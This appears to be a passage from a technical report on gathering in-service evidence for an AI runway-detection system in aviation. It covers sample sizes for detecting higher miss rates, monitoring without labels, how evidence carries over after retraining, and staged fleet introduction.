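Small increases are much harder to detect than large ones. To distinguish a failure probability p₁ from a lower one p₀, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the increase, an airline needs roughly

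n = [(1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

approaches. For a rise from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, this is about 80,000. The airline would expect eight misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13. The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives a false-alarm risk of about 6% and a detection chance of 81%.

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly four approaches a day would need 200 days to collect the 80,000 approaches required to detect a doubling of the failure probability from 10⁻⁴. If the probability rose tenfold, to 10⁻³, the airline could raise the alarm at the second miss in 3,000 approaches, which would give a similar chance of detection and take only about a week. Detecting a doubling from 10⁻⁷ would take the same fleet about 550 years.

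A good service record is also evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. A summer of perfect operation is little evidence of how the system will perform in snow, and a record from 100 aircraft based in one region does not resolve doubts about its performance at airports elsewhere.

### Noticing a failure without a label

Pictures taken in service, unlike test pictures, do not have the runway already marked, and a network that misses a runway cannot report the miss. The recorded data that EASA asks for are useful only if someone can later work out the right answer from them.

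Later events sometimes show whether a system's output was correct. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor for predictions of how other road users will move, which researchers checked against their actual movements. In a large US trial of collision warnings, instruments recorded video, along with data ten times a second. Analysts then sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases in which the system correctly gave no alert.

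A runway detector is easier to check. An airline can store the pictures and use the aircraft's satellite position and a runway database to calculate where the runway should have appeared in each one. A computer can do this for all 80,000 approaches, and people need to review only the cases where the detector's output differs from the calculated position. The check fails where the database is wrong or the satellite signal is poor, and it doesn't settle whether failing to detect a runway hidden by fog should count as a miss.

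If the airline notices only half of all misses, it needs about 160,000 approaches to detect a doubling of the miss rate, assuming the share it notices stays the same. That share could fall if pilots report misses only when they can see the runway themselves. If more flights take place in haze, the detector may miss more runways while pilots notice a smaller share of the misses, so the number of reports could stay the same.

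Airlines can also monitor the inputs for drift, a gradual change in what the camera sees. This needs no labels, but it may flag harmless changes and can miss a decline in the network's performance that the chosen statistics do not show. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that guidance for the in-service phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. DNV (2026), a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, says one-time approval is not enough for AI because models, data and operating conditions change.

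### What survives retraining

When the detector misses runways in haze, its developers will want to add hazy pictures to the training data and retrain it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. This strict rule discourages developers from fixing known problems, because every update resets the count of supporting tests to zero.

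Counting all the evidence gathered before retraining would overstate confidence in the retrained network, because retraining can make a network worse on pictures it used to handle. Bishop and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that repairs to machine-learning systems may just move the failure probability up and down without any lasting improvement.

The value of the old evidence depends on how sure the assessor is that the new situation is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate this for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Their assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ in each season and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the failure probability in summer is at most 10⁻³. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is at least 84.4% with no winter evidence, and about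 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving hardly helps, because it cannot show whether summer is worse.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Retraining may well be the harder case, because weather records can support the belief that summer is no worse, but no comparable record exists for a new set of weights. Zhao and colleagues found that if the prior belief that an update is no worse is only 80%, the new version could need more driving than the original.

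Stored pictures offer a more direct comparison. A new detector can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two give different answers, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the two disagree).

Developers can estimate the last term without labels by running both versions on recorded approaches. If the versions agree on all of 29,956 randomly chosen approaches, the new version adds at most 10⁻⁴ to the old failure probability, at 95% confidence. A retrained network will probably disagree with the old version more often than that, and people then have to check which version is right in each case. Developers must also keep these approaches out of the training data, as with any test set.

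### Introducing a system in stages

A safety claim may be wrong, and service data reveal large errors quickly, so it makes sense to begin with few aircraft in easy conditions and relax the limits as evidence accumulates. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, contrast this with traditional safety engineering, which assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough for mass production. They would accept a self-driving car whose expected safety is adequate, even if the true risk might be higher, provided that service feedback quickly reduces the uncertainty.

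Bishop and colleagues work out how fast such a fleet may grow. If an assessor is 92% sure that a system has no dangerous design faults, any period of operation without a mishap supports 95% confidence in five times as much further operation. For a fleet of constant size, two good months cover the next ten. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from zero, the total operation grows with the square of time, so the period covered is only

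√(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45

times as long as the past one. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and the manufacturer then starts adding ten a month. The period covered drops to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

A "mishap" here must mean an accident or near miss involving the whole aircraft, because nobody could be 92% sure that a runway detector never misses a runway. In this model, even one mishap destroys the 92% confidence that none will occur. The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. An airline that moves from daylight to night approaches needs new evidence before it relies on the old record.

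The main objection is that the first users bear the risk. In the earlier example, the probability of a miss is 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the first approach and about 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 successful ones. Starting with ten aircraft instead of 1,000 leaves that first approach just as risky, but limits the harm done before someone reacts. If the detector really misses one runway in 100 and the airline takes a week to switch it off, 1,000 aircraft making four approaches a day each would miss about 280 runways in that week, and ten aircraft would miss about three.

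Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which a system's provisional rating rises after a period of operation, and say the risk analysis has to include this "period of greater risk". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports the counterargument that staged introduction is inevitable, because any claim of extreme safety has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. This leaves open who should be on board during the early flights and whether they should know about the greater risk.

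A runway detector can avoid much of this problem because it can run in the background while the crew lands with existing equipment. An airline could let it advise pilots by day and run it in the background at night until it had recorded enough night approaches to extend its use. Those recordings would not show how pilots behave once they trust its advice, so the first crews to use it at night would still face an unmeasured risk.
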